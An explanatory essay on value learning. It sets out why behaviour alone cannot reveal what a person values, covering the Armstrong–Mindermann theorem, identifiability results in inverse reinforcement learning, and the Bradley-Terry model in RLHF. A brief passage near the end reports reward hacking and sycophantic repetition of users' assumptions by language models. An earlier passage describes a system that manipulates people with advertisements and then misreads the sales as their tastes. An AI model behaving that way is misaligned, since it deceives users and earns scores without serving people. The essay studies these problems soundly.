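# Are the assumptions behind value learning products of culture or evolution, and how could they be judged?

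## Value learning and the assumptions it needs

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value, usually from what they do, instead of being given a goal written by its designers. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the task as building systems that learn human values and then act in accordance with them. Any such system needs an assumption about how values show in behaviour. Suppose a woman buys a packet of cigarettes at the same kiosk every morning. One observer concludes that she wants cigarettes, while another concludes that she wants to quit and keeps failing. Both observers will correctly predict that she buys a packet tomorrow, so her purchases alone cannot show which of them is right about what she wants.

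Many smokers wish they did not smoke. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, analysed a nationally representative 2014 survey of US adults and found that 71.5% of smokers regretted having started, although the vast majority of smokers carry on. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit to illustrate how inference about preferences goes wrong. They pointed out that a model of that person can predict well and still fail to identify what the person values.

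Designers turn to value learning because most goals are hard to write down. Chess is an exception, because a program can train itself on a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no ready-made score. Designers could instead have the system copy people, but a system that copies a smoker will buy cigarettes. Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the larger aim of learning what people care about so that a more capable system can pursue it better than they could. To improve on the smoker's choices, the system needs some idea of where she goes wrong. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, says the difficulty is separating the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part, and he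 urges researchers to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes.

### Reward function, planner and policy

The smoker's policy, in the machine learning sense, is the complete rule for what she does in each situation. She buys a packet on the way to work, goes to the petrol station when the kiosk is shut, throws the packet away on New Year's Eve and buys another on the third of January. Her reward function is a formal statement of how much she values each state or action, such as the cigarette, the money it costs and her health at sixty. Her planner is the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns her reward function into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe the policy as the result of applying the planner to the reward function.

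An observer can see the policy at most, and has to infer the planner and the reward function together. A decomposition of the policy is a planner and a reward function that would produce it. At least two decompositions produce the smoker's purchases. In one, her planner is sound and her reward function ranks smoking above the money and health she loses by it. In the other, her reward function ranks health higher, but her planner has a present bias, which means it gives extra weight to what happens now, and this counts as an error in planning. She buys cigarettes because the cigarette is always near and the illness is always far off.

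Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for making such inferences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that scores well on it, whereas IRL starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. Google Maps researchers have since used it on 110 million trips to fit a model, with 360 million parameters, of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%, according to Rawat and Rust, who know of no larger published application of IRL.

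To infer a reward function from behaviour, IRL needs an assumption about the planner, usually that it works nearly perfectly. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this a big limitation. They give the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats every choice as the person's best will misjudge their taste. The assumption has a long history in economics. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often take rational choice theory for granted, and so model people as approximately maximising expected utility.

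This assumption may do little harm for route choice, since a driver who takes the longer road by the sea probably likes the sea. But for the smoker, it decides the whole question in the first observer's favour, because it implies that a smoker who buys cigarettes wants them.

Developers who train language models on human feedback use a related method. As *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains, people give preference feedback on the model's outputs instead of demonstrating a task. The training procedure then fits a reward function to that feedback. People may also judge answers in haste or ignorance, so the developers face the same question about mistakes.

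### What makes an assumption normative

A normative assumption favours one decomposition over another when both predict the same behaviour. Two examples are "people want what they repeatedly buy" and "people did not really want what they later regret". An ordinary assumption about behaviour, such as that the smoker will buy fewer packets if the price doubles, can be tested by doubling the price. Her purchases cannot show whether she is making a mistake, because a mistake here is a gap between what she does and what would best serve her reward function. To choose that reward function, the observer already needs some view of which acts were mistakes. The normative assumption supplies this view, and it is normative because it sets a standard that behaviour can fail to meet. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even perfect knowledge of a policy leaves the choice of decomposition open. They say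 that normative assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

People make these assumptions so readily that they rarely notice them. Sotala describes a task in which a child points at one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the fuller tray, although they understand the rule. An observer who assumed that the children were near-perfect planners would have to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because of what adults already believe about small children and sweets.

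Trusting what the smoker says she wants over what she buys is another normative assumption, though it may be a good one. Her answers are part of her policy, just as her purchases are. Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions* that people sometimes lie, mislead or tell less than the full truth, and that their opinions are also subject to biases. A smoker may tell an interviewer that she would like to quit because that is the respectable answer. In the discussion under the essay, Shah considers a roughly similar proposal, which treats anything people do as a possible mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thinks it is better than most such models, but it still builds in a claim about people that could be wrong.

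Brain data would not remove the need for assumptions either. Wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, and some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. A brain scan might therefore show that the smoker craves cigarettes but barely enjoys them. Deciding whether the craving or the enjoyment reveals her values would still require a standard. Sotala favors liking because wanting without liking seems closer to an undesired compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

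### Contingent values and contingent assumptions

Here, a value or assumption is contingent if it would have been different had its holder been raised differently or the species evolved differently. Values can be contingent, and so can the assumptions observers use to infer values from behaviour.

People's statements about their values vary, whether or not the values themselves do. The Global Youth Tobacco Survey asked smokers aged 13 to 15 whether they wanted to stop smoking now. *Current Tobacco Smoking and Desire to Quit Smoking Among Students* reports that across 51 countries, the share who said yes ranged from 32.1% in Uruguay to 90.2% in the Philippines.

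The assumptions people use to infer someone's values may vary from one observer to another. Two observers could agree on every fact about the smoker, and want the same things for themselves, and still disagree about whether she is failing at something. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, who compared American and Indian assessments of the same behaviours and found systematically different explanations.

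Variation in assumptions is not necessarily a reason to doubt them. Beliefs about what causes cholera have varied widely by place and century, but a doctor who learns this has no reason to stop believing that bacteria cause it, because she has evidence that does not depend on where she grew up. It is less clear what the corresponding evidence for normative assumptions would be. Philosophers have a parallel dispute about morality. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce use the evolutionary origins of moral belief to challenge moral realism, while *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the evolutionary premises of such arguments.

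Survey figures can mix the first question with the second. In South Korea, 66.4% of adult smokers intend to quit, but only 35.4% intend to do so within six months, according to *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*. One observer will conclude from the gap that many of these smokers do not much want to quit, while another will conclude that they want to quit a good deal but keep putting it off. Each observer has to add an assumption to get from the smokers' answers to what they value.

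Contingent values are not in themselves a problem for value learning. If a teenager in Manila wants to stop smoking and one in Montevideo does not, a system can infer a different reward function for each, as it was designed to do. A contingent assumption is harder to deal with because the system uses it to make those inferences. If the assumption is wrong, the system will misinterpret any further data about the teenagers in the same way.

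### Upbringing and natural selection

Researchers can look for the effects of upbringing by comparing people from different cultures or families, but these comparisons would not reveal the effects of natural selection that everyone may share. If everyone agreed on an assumption, that would be evidence against its coming from a particular upbringing, but it would not show that a species with a different evolutionary past would share it.

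Natural selection has clearly helped shape what people value. Sotala explains that organisms cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness, so evolution should favour those whose reward function rewards whatever was adaptive in the past. Hunger and tissue damage, for example, are unpleasant, and people learn to avoid what causes them. This accounts for part of the smoker's reward function, but whether selection also shaped how observers infer what other people want is a separate question.

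Culture and evolution are also hard to separate as sources of these assumptions. Some writers have argued that humans' utility functions should have a similar structure because all humans belong to one species. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, finds this argument uncompelling as it stands, since cultural learning plays a crucial role in human cognitive evolution. People inherited a capacity to take on the habits of those around them, so an observer's assumption about motives could come from both evolution and culture.

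Observation cannot supply the normative assumptions that value learning needs, so people supply them, and people's sense of what is rational is shaped by their past. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave experimental subjects the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's preferences violate a standard axiom of rational choice. The subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a decomposition of someone's behaviour contains information about whoever made it, including their cultural background, personality and past. A system built on such a decomposition would learn the smoker's values as they appear to an observer with a particular upbringing, from a species with a particular evolutionary past.

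### Acting on a wrong reading

Governments that tax cigarettes face a version of the problem. Under the theory of rational addiction, smokers take the future harms of addiction fully into account and smoke because the pleasure outweighs them. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) tested whether smokers look ahead at all. It used US birth records, which note whether the mother smokes, to track smoking in the months between a state's enactment of a cigarette tax and the date it took effect. Smoking fell before prices rose, so smokers do look ahead. But a model in which smokers look ahead and also have a present bias predicts much the same response, and Gruber and Köszegi could not tell the two models apart with their data.

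The models nevertheless imply different taxes. If smokers plan soundly, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they have a present bias, it should also reflect the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at around $30 a packet, about 100 times their figure for the harm to others. In their simulations, even a modest bias raised the best tax by at least a dollar a packet.

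An AI system acting for the smoker would make the same choice for her many times a day. If it assumes she wants what she buys, when in fact she wants to quit, it will find the cheapest supplier and reorder before the packet runs out. The more capable the system is, the fewer chances she has to run out and reconsider. The system could also make the opposite error. If a woman has weighed the risks and likes smoking, her assistant could repeatedly fail to order her cigarettes because it relies on somebody else's view of what a reasonable person wants.

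The system can also help produce the behaviour it then misreads. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, infers that they really like it. If the system assumes a near-perfect planner, it treats every sale the advertisement causes as further evidence of the customer's taste and a reason to show the advertisement again.

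## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person values

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly, and so could learn nothing more by watching her, can still assign her any reward function.

In their notation, a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy π if p(R) = π. According to their Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R there is some planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

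Such a planner is a poor description of anyone, but it predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, so no observation counts against it. The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing the policy does so under some reward function. An observer who is sure how people plan can therefore find values that fit the behaviour, as long as the assumed planner could produce it.

### Cake and salad

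In the simplest example, a person choosing between cake and salad always takes the cake. Her reward function is a pair of numbers, the first for cake and the second for salad. She would take the cake if her reward function were (1, 0) and her planner were rational. She would also take it if her reward function were (0, 1) and her planner were anti-rational, meaning that it always picks the worst option.

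A system that has watched her now has to choose her dessert. Its loss depends on which reward function is hers:

| What the system serves | Loss if her rewards are (1, 0) | Loss if her rewards are (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cake | 0 | 1 |
| Always salad | 1 | 0 |
| A coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the system serves cake with probability q. It loses 1 − q under (1, 0) and q under (0, 1). The two losses add to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5 for any q, and the coin flip (q = 0.5) reaches that minimum.

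The example illustrates a general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann took from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that receive a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy σ that the system follows,

max over R of Loss(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Loss(σ′, R).

Under some reward function, the system's policy is at least half as bad as the worst result any policy could have under any reward function. Theorem 1 means that the person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper and published the referees' reports (NeurIPS, 2018). One referee complained that this bound was Everitt's theorem with little added, and thought the valuable part of the paper was its argument about simplicity.

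The bound describes the worst case and doesn't measure how likely that case is. Hardly anyone would flip a coin to decide what to serve a guest who always takes cake, because hardly anyone assigns the anti-rational planner a significant probability.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions directly from the policy and call them degenerate. They work for any policy, including the smoker's.

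One pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with an indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever the reward. On this reading the smoker values nothing. Another pair combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this reading she wants to buy the packet, then wants to throw it away on New Year's Eve, then wants to buy the next one, each for its own sake. The last pair reverses both parts of the previous one. Its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this reading she hates everything she does and chooses each action because she hates it.

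A system that adopted the indifferent pair would have no reason to do anything for her. With the greedy pair it would help her relapse when she usually does, and with the double negative it would try to stop her from doing anything she now does. None of the pairs allows for an ordinary mistake, because her loss is zero at every step under the indifferent and greedy pairs and 1 at every step under the double negative. The greedy pair happens to match the sensible reading in the cake example, so it looks absurd only when applied to a person with a more complicated life.

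In an informal essay on the same result, Armstrong describes a machine whose whole program is known. It keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second one instead. Another press of the switch sends it back to the first. The same program fits three accounts of what the machine values. If it values pressing the first button, the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. If it values pressing the second, the switch releases it from something like an annoying social obligation. If it values pressing whichever button it is currently pressing, the switch changes its tastes.

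### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Theorem 1 is one of the no free lunch theorems, under which no method of learning succeeds without some assumption about the problem. Researchers usually rely on Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler explanations that fit the data are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's main new claim is that this assumption is not enough to infer values from behaviour.

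They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain them.

The argument goes through the policy. Take the simplest decomposition of the smoker's policy, whatever it is. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output her policy. So her policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. A program for her policy, in turn, needs only a few more instructions to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair they are "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and a reward of zero. For the greedy pair they are "give 1 to what this policy does and 0 to anything else"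 and a search for the highest number. Writing K for complexity and c for the length of all these extra instructions,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c.

Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra instructions take 200. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 1,000,200 bits. If the sensible pair, in which the smoker values her health and has a present bias, takes 1,050,000 bits, anyone applying Occam's razor will reject it in favour of a pair in which the smoker values nothing.

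It is also hard to use the razor to tell a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice and gives p(R), which is the smoker's policy. The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits her behaviour whenever (p, R) does, and its description is only two minus signs longer. Under this pair, she values illness over health, but her planner reverses her values and then applies the usual present bias. A system that adopted this pair and tried to give her what it took her to value would make her as ill as it could.

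### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, for a suitable programming language, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). They conjectured, but did not prove, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They stated this conjecture informally because an exact definition of a sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

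One argument that behaviour alone cannot show what a person values concerns the detail in human biases. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair, meaning a set of values and a way of acting on them, has to include the size of this bias for each product and each person. The policy, which describes only how people behave, includes the prices they would pay but does not mark any part of a price as a mistake. Another argument is that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so choosing one sensible pair adds information that the policy lacks. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for deriving values from behaviour and have not yet found one.

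These arguments make it likely that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. A human's policy is also very complex, and the shortest program for it might first compute the sensible planner and reward function and then apply the planner to the reward function. In that case, the sensible pair would have minimal or nearly minimal complexity, and the degenerate pairs, which all contain the policy, would be slightly more complex. This would be easier to believe if the brain kept one set of values separate from the machinery that acts on them, but its distinct processes for wanting and liking suggest a messier arrangement.

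The NeurIPS referee called the corresponding step in the submitted version a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, but later found the explanation convincing. The referee also worried about the size of the constant, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability with each extra bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest by 200 bits, the razor would select it with near certainty, even though a constant of 200 bits looks small beside a million. For the degenerate pairs, the case against the razor therefore depends heavily on the unproved conjecture. It depends less on the conjecture for (−p, −R), because two minus signs may add only a few bits.

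Ruling out (−p, −R) requires very little beyond a preference for simplicity. In the comments on Armstrong's essay, one reader proposed requiring that the planner be quick to compute and much better than chance at achieving R. Another said he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and thought this was enough to rule out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong replied that each such fact removes some candidates but leaves a great many others that are still simpler than the sensible pair. In his view, adding enough facts to single out the sensible pair amounts to specifying that pair by hand.

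The commenters are right that a few assumptions rule out the absurd readings, but both serious readings of the smoker satisfy all of those assumptions. Whether she wants to smoke and plans soundly, or wants to be healthy and has a present bias, her planner does far better than chance and is quick to compute. Assuming that people do better than chance can also mislead. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people may be making the future worse than random action would, through effects they do not understand. A system that assumed they were good at getting what they want would infer that they want the worse future.

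### Programming languages, running time and machine learning

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair, and the razor would then select that pair. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires only that the language have short programs for the operations it uses, such as applying a planner, reversing a sign and searching for a maximum, as ordinary programming languages do. The designer of the special language would have to know the sensible pair in advance, so the choice of language would itself be a normative assumption.

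Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the indifferent and greedy pairs still do well when running time is counted as well as length. They consider two measures, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds its logarithm. The indifferent pair does well on both because it never uses the reward function and runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair's planner would normally have to run the whole policy once for each available action to find the one that scores 1, so they let it read the program that computes the reward. If that program has the form "1 for what this policy does", the planner skips the search and runs the policy once. They only sketch this proof.

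Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow hybrids that use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

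In practice, engineers push models towards simpler solutions during training with techniques called regularisation, rather than with Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Shah found the proof suggestive but observed, in a note introducing Armstrong's essay, that it does not clearly extend to regularisation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) likewise describes the result as being about algorithms that favour joint simplicity of planner and reward.

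Skalse and Abate proved a related result for the easier case in which the observer already knows the planner. If two reward functions produce the same policy, a learner given only the policy must give the same answer for both, whatever rule it uses to choose among reward functions. It will therefore be wrong about one of them if the difference between them matters. A good rule can make the error smaller. Picking a reward function in the middle of those that fit can at best halve the learner's worst error, much as the coin flip halves the worst loss in the cake example.

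Theorem 1 applies unchanged to practical systems because it does not rely on simplicity. If the training data consist only of behaviour, every combination of planner and reward function that predicts the behaviour fits the data equally well. A neural network trained on such data may still learn a sensible combination, but only because its developers gave it a design or starting point that favoured that combination.

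### Ambiguity that more environments can reduce

IRL researchers knew from the start that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) classified the causes, assuming that the person plans perfectly. Some of the ambiguity is only a choice of scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Experiments also can't rule out that a person values everything equally, because such a person might do anything. The rest of the ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too few situations, and Amin and Singh proved that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove it.

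For example, suppose an observer knows that a dinner guest plans rationally, and sets the value of cake to her at 1 and salad at 0. To find where fruit falls between them, the observer asks her to choose between fruit for certain and a gamble with an even chance of cake or salad. If she takes the fruit, it is worth at least 0.5 to her, and the next gamble can offer a 0.75 chance of cake. Ten such choices locate the value of fruit to within about a thousandth.

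Suppose the guest's planner is anti-rational and all her values are reversed. She still makes the same choice in every gamble, so the observer precisely measures the opposite of what she values, and more gambles would only make the measurement more precise. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in every possible environment, so the ambiguity they describe remains after all such experiments.

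*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of a reward function a policy leaves undetermined when the planner is noisily rational and the level of noise is known. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1. The remaining n numbers concern how reward is divided between the present and the future. For example, someone who walks to a café every morning may enjoy the walk or only the coffee. Watching a less patient person with the same values helps to separate the two, since he will skip the walk unless he likes walking. The paper proves that behaviour under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a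 constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for this when two or three people share a reward function.

All of these results depend on knowing the planner. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), an observer who has the discount rates wrong may infer a set of reward functions that excludes the true one. Even an observer who knows the planner exactly may be unable to tell which reward function is the true one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) deals with people who do not discount the future at a steady rate, such as a smoker with a present bias. For every reward function there is another that leads such a person to behave identically in the same environment, but would call for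 different behaviour if she discounted steadily. A system designed to correct the smoker's bias needs to know which of the two reward functions is hers, and it cannot learn this by observing her in that environment.

An observer who assumes less about the planner can infer less from behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered a person who is still learning, and assumed only that her average loss shrinks towards zero over time. They found that, in general, her behaviour then shows which action she prefers in each situation but not how she ranks the others. They could bound the error in the whole inferred reward function only by assuming more, for instance that she is noisily rational.

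*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour leaves open how an agent thinks the world works. The smoker might value her health and plan soundly, but believe that her brand is harmless.

Researchers have recently treated Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a limit to design around. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the reason that every method must either assume how rewards lead to behaviour or learn this from data. The paper's method trains on examples that pair behaviour with known rewards. It avoids the theorem because those rewards come from a source other than the behaviour.

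### Hume's gap between is and ought

David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that concern only what is. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". They also put it in terms of probability. To learn from behaviour, an observer needs to know how probable the policy π would be if the person had reward function R:

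P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p.

The last term, P(p), is the probability that a person has planner p before anyone has observed her. The sum cannot be calculated without it. In the cake example, suppose the observer gives the rational planner a probability of 0.9 and the anti-rational one 0.1, and has no prior view about whether she prefers cake or salad. If she always takes cake, she is then nine times as likely to prefer cake as salad, and serving cake has an expected loss of 0.1, against 0.5 for a coin flip. If each planner had a probability of 0.5, the observer would learn nothing about her tastes from her choices. People do judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation.

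The comparison with Hume is inexact, because whether the smoker wants to quit seems to be a fact about her, even though her purchases don't settle it. Someone could accept the theorem without thinking that her wants involve any "ought". A commenter on Armstrong's essay took the contrary view that people are not made of a planner and a reward function, so no decomposition is true, though some are more useful than others. Armstrong and Mindermann refer to a "true decomposition" in their abstract, but later define a reasonable decomposition as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality.

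If there is a fact about what someone wants, it may lie in how she reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a full house. She may want to win money, having worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, having judged from his confident play that he holds four tens. Her action is the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each case, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour, and anyone who reads the programs can tell what she wants. But the reader has to trust that a variable called "probability of winning" really stands for that, and the corresponding parts of a brain have no labels.

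## The assumptions in use and what follows when one is wrong

Researchers usually assume that the planner is noisily rational, meaning that people choose better options more often but make random errors. Some have also built particular biases into the planner, or proposed treating people's regrets, statements and thought processes as evidence of what they value.

### Noisy rationality

Suppose option c has expected value U(c) to the person choosing. Under noisy rationality, she chooses it with probability

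P(c) = exp(U(c) / T) ÷ Σ exp(U(c′) / T), summed over all her options c′.

T is the temperature, which sets how random her choices are. When it is close to zero she nearly always takes the best option, and when it is very high she picks almost at random. If she can only smoke or not smoke, all that matters is the margin m by which smoking is better for her:

P(smoke) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m / T)).

At temperature 1, she smokes half the time if the margin is 0, 73% of the time if it is +1 and 88% of the time if it is +2. An observer uses the formula in reverse, so if he sees her smoke 73% of the time, he infers a margin of +1.

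*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists several reasons for the formula's popularity. Changing one number lets it describe anything from random to perfect choice. It is also the most random rule that matches certain facts about the observed behaviour, so in that sense it adds little to them. Another derivation treats the person as spending energy to find out which option is best. The formula excludes the anti-rational planner, because at any positive temperature a better option is more likely to be chosen than a worse one.

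The formula also implies that adding an option never changes the odds between the existing ones, which is often false. Say a smoker likes cigarettes and nicotine gum equally and buys each half the time. The kiosk then starts selling the same cigarettes in a second colour of packet. The formula predicts that she will now buy gum only a third of the time, but she would probably keep buying gum half the time and split her cigarette purchases between the two colours. An observer who fitted the formula to her purchases would conclude that gum had become worth about 0.7 more to her than cigarettes.

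A more serious problem for value learning is that the formula treats errors as random, whereas many human errors all go the same way. If smoking were really worth −4 to the smoker, a noisily rational planner at temperature 1 would have her smoke on fewer than 2% of occasions. An observer using this model who sees her smoke on 73% of occasions will therefore reject the idea that smoking is bad for her, and will become more confident each time she smokes. Armstrong and Mindermann also write that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference.

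### The same formula in language models

Developers of language models make nearly the same assumption when they train on human feedback. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) traces back through Bradley and Terry to earlier work by Thurstone and Zermelo, gives the probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B:

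P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Here r is the reward for each answer. The formula is noisy rationality with two options and a temperature of 1. If 73% of raters prefer A, its reward is 1 higher than B's. Developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts r for new answers, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, has no separate reward model but still trains the language model on an error measure derived from Bradley-Terry.

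*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, because raters' choices also reflect fatigue, their instructions, their expertise and their disagreements about values. Disagreement is a problem because a 73% majority for A could mean that every rater slightly prefers A, or that 73 in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparing two answers at a time cannot identify the different types of rater, and that raters would have to rank three or more answers. Preferences can also go in a circle. If 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, the best-fitting rewards are equal, as though the raters had no preferences.

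When raters differ in ways the developers do not record, the learned rewards can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose 60 raters find a blunt answer about quitting smoking better by 1, 40 find a gentle answer better by 10, and each always picks the answer they prefer. The blunt answer wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although the gentle answer is better by 3.4 on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that this can happen. If developers draw pairs uniformly, training ranks answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, known as the Borda count, and not by their expected value. The paper's own experiments drew candidates mostly from the model's predictions, and in 107 of 153 conditions the resulting order did not match the Borda count either.

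Some of the error arises because raters never compare certain kinds of answers with each other. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the example of raters who compare step-by-step answers only with other step-by-step answers, and short answers only with other short ones. The reward model can learn the right order within each group but has little evidence about whether a good short answer is better than a mediocre step-by-step one. The paper also shows that Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee a learned reward numerically close to the true one.

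These errors matter more once developers optimise for the learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores for answers that people judge poor, as a problem of decision-making with a misspecified model. A reward model may predict existing ratings accurately and still be wrong about the unusual answers that score highest, such as very long or repetitive ones. Raters' biases add to the problem. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), language models that maximise immediate approval come to repeat the user's initial assumptions. A reward model trained on those approvals scores agreement as part of a good answer, just as an observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the smoker wants every cigarette.

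### Writing the bias into the planner

The obvious remedy is to give the planner human biases. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of present bias in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so she takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

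Evans and colleagues distinguished people who foresee such changes of mind from people who do not. In their example, the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A naive planner takes this route expecting to walk past the shop, but turns in when the doughnuts are close. A sophisticated planner knows that she would turn in, so she takes a longer route. From the observed route, their program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and planner types. Given the naive route, it infers either that the person's choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the doughnuts. If she valued it much more, she would have walked past the shop.

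In another test, the person chose doughnuts on two occasions and the café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a version without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human subjects who saw the same three routes, 54% said she preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points. In an experiment with 120 subjects, most favoured explanations involving temptation, but they had already seen the person walk to the café twice. Subjects who had not seen those trips more often suggested that she did not know about a nearer shop or liked one shop better.

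Evans and colleagues used these human judgements as their standard of accuracy, reasoning that people are expert at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings. Agreement with the subjects is good evidence that the program shares their assumptions, but weaker evidence that those assumptions are correct. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority for further work.

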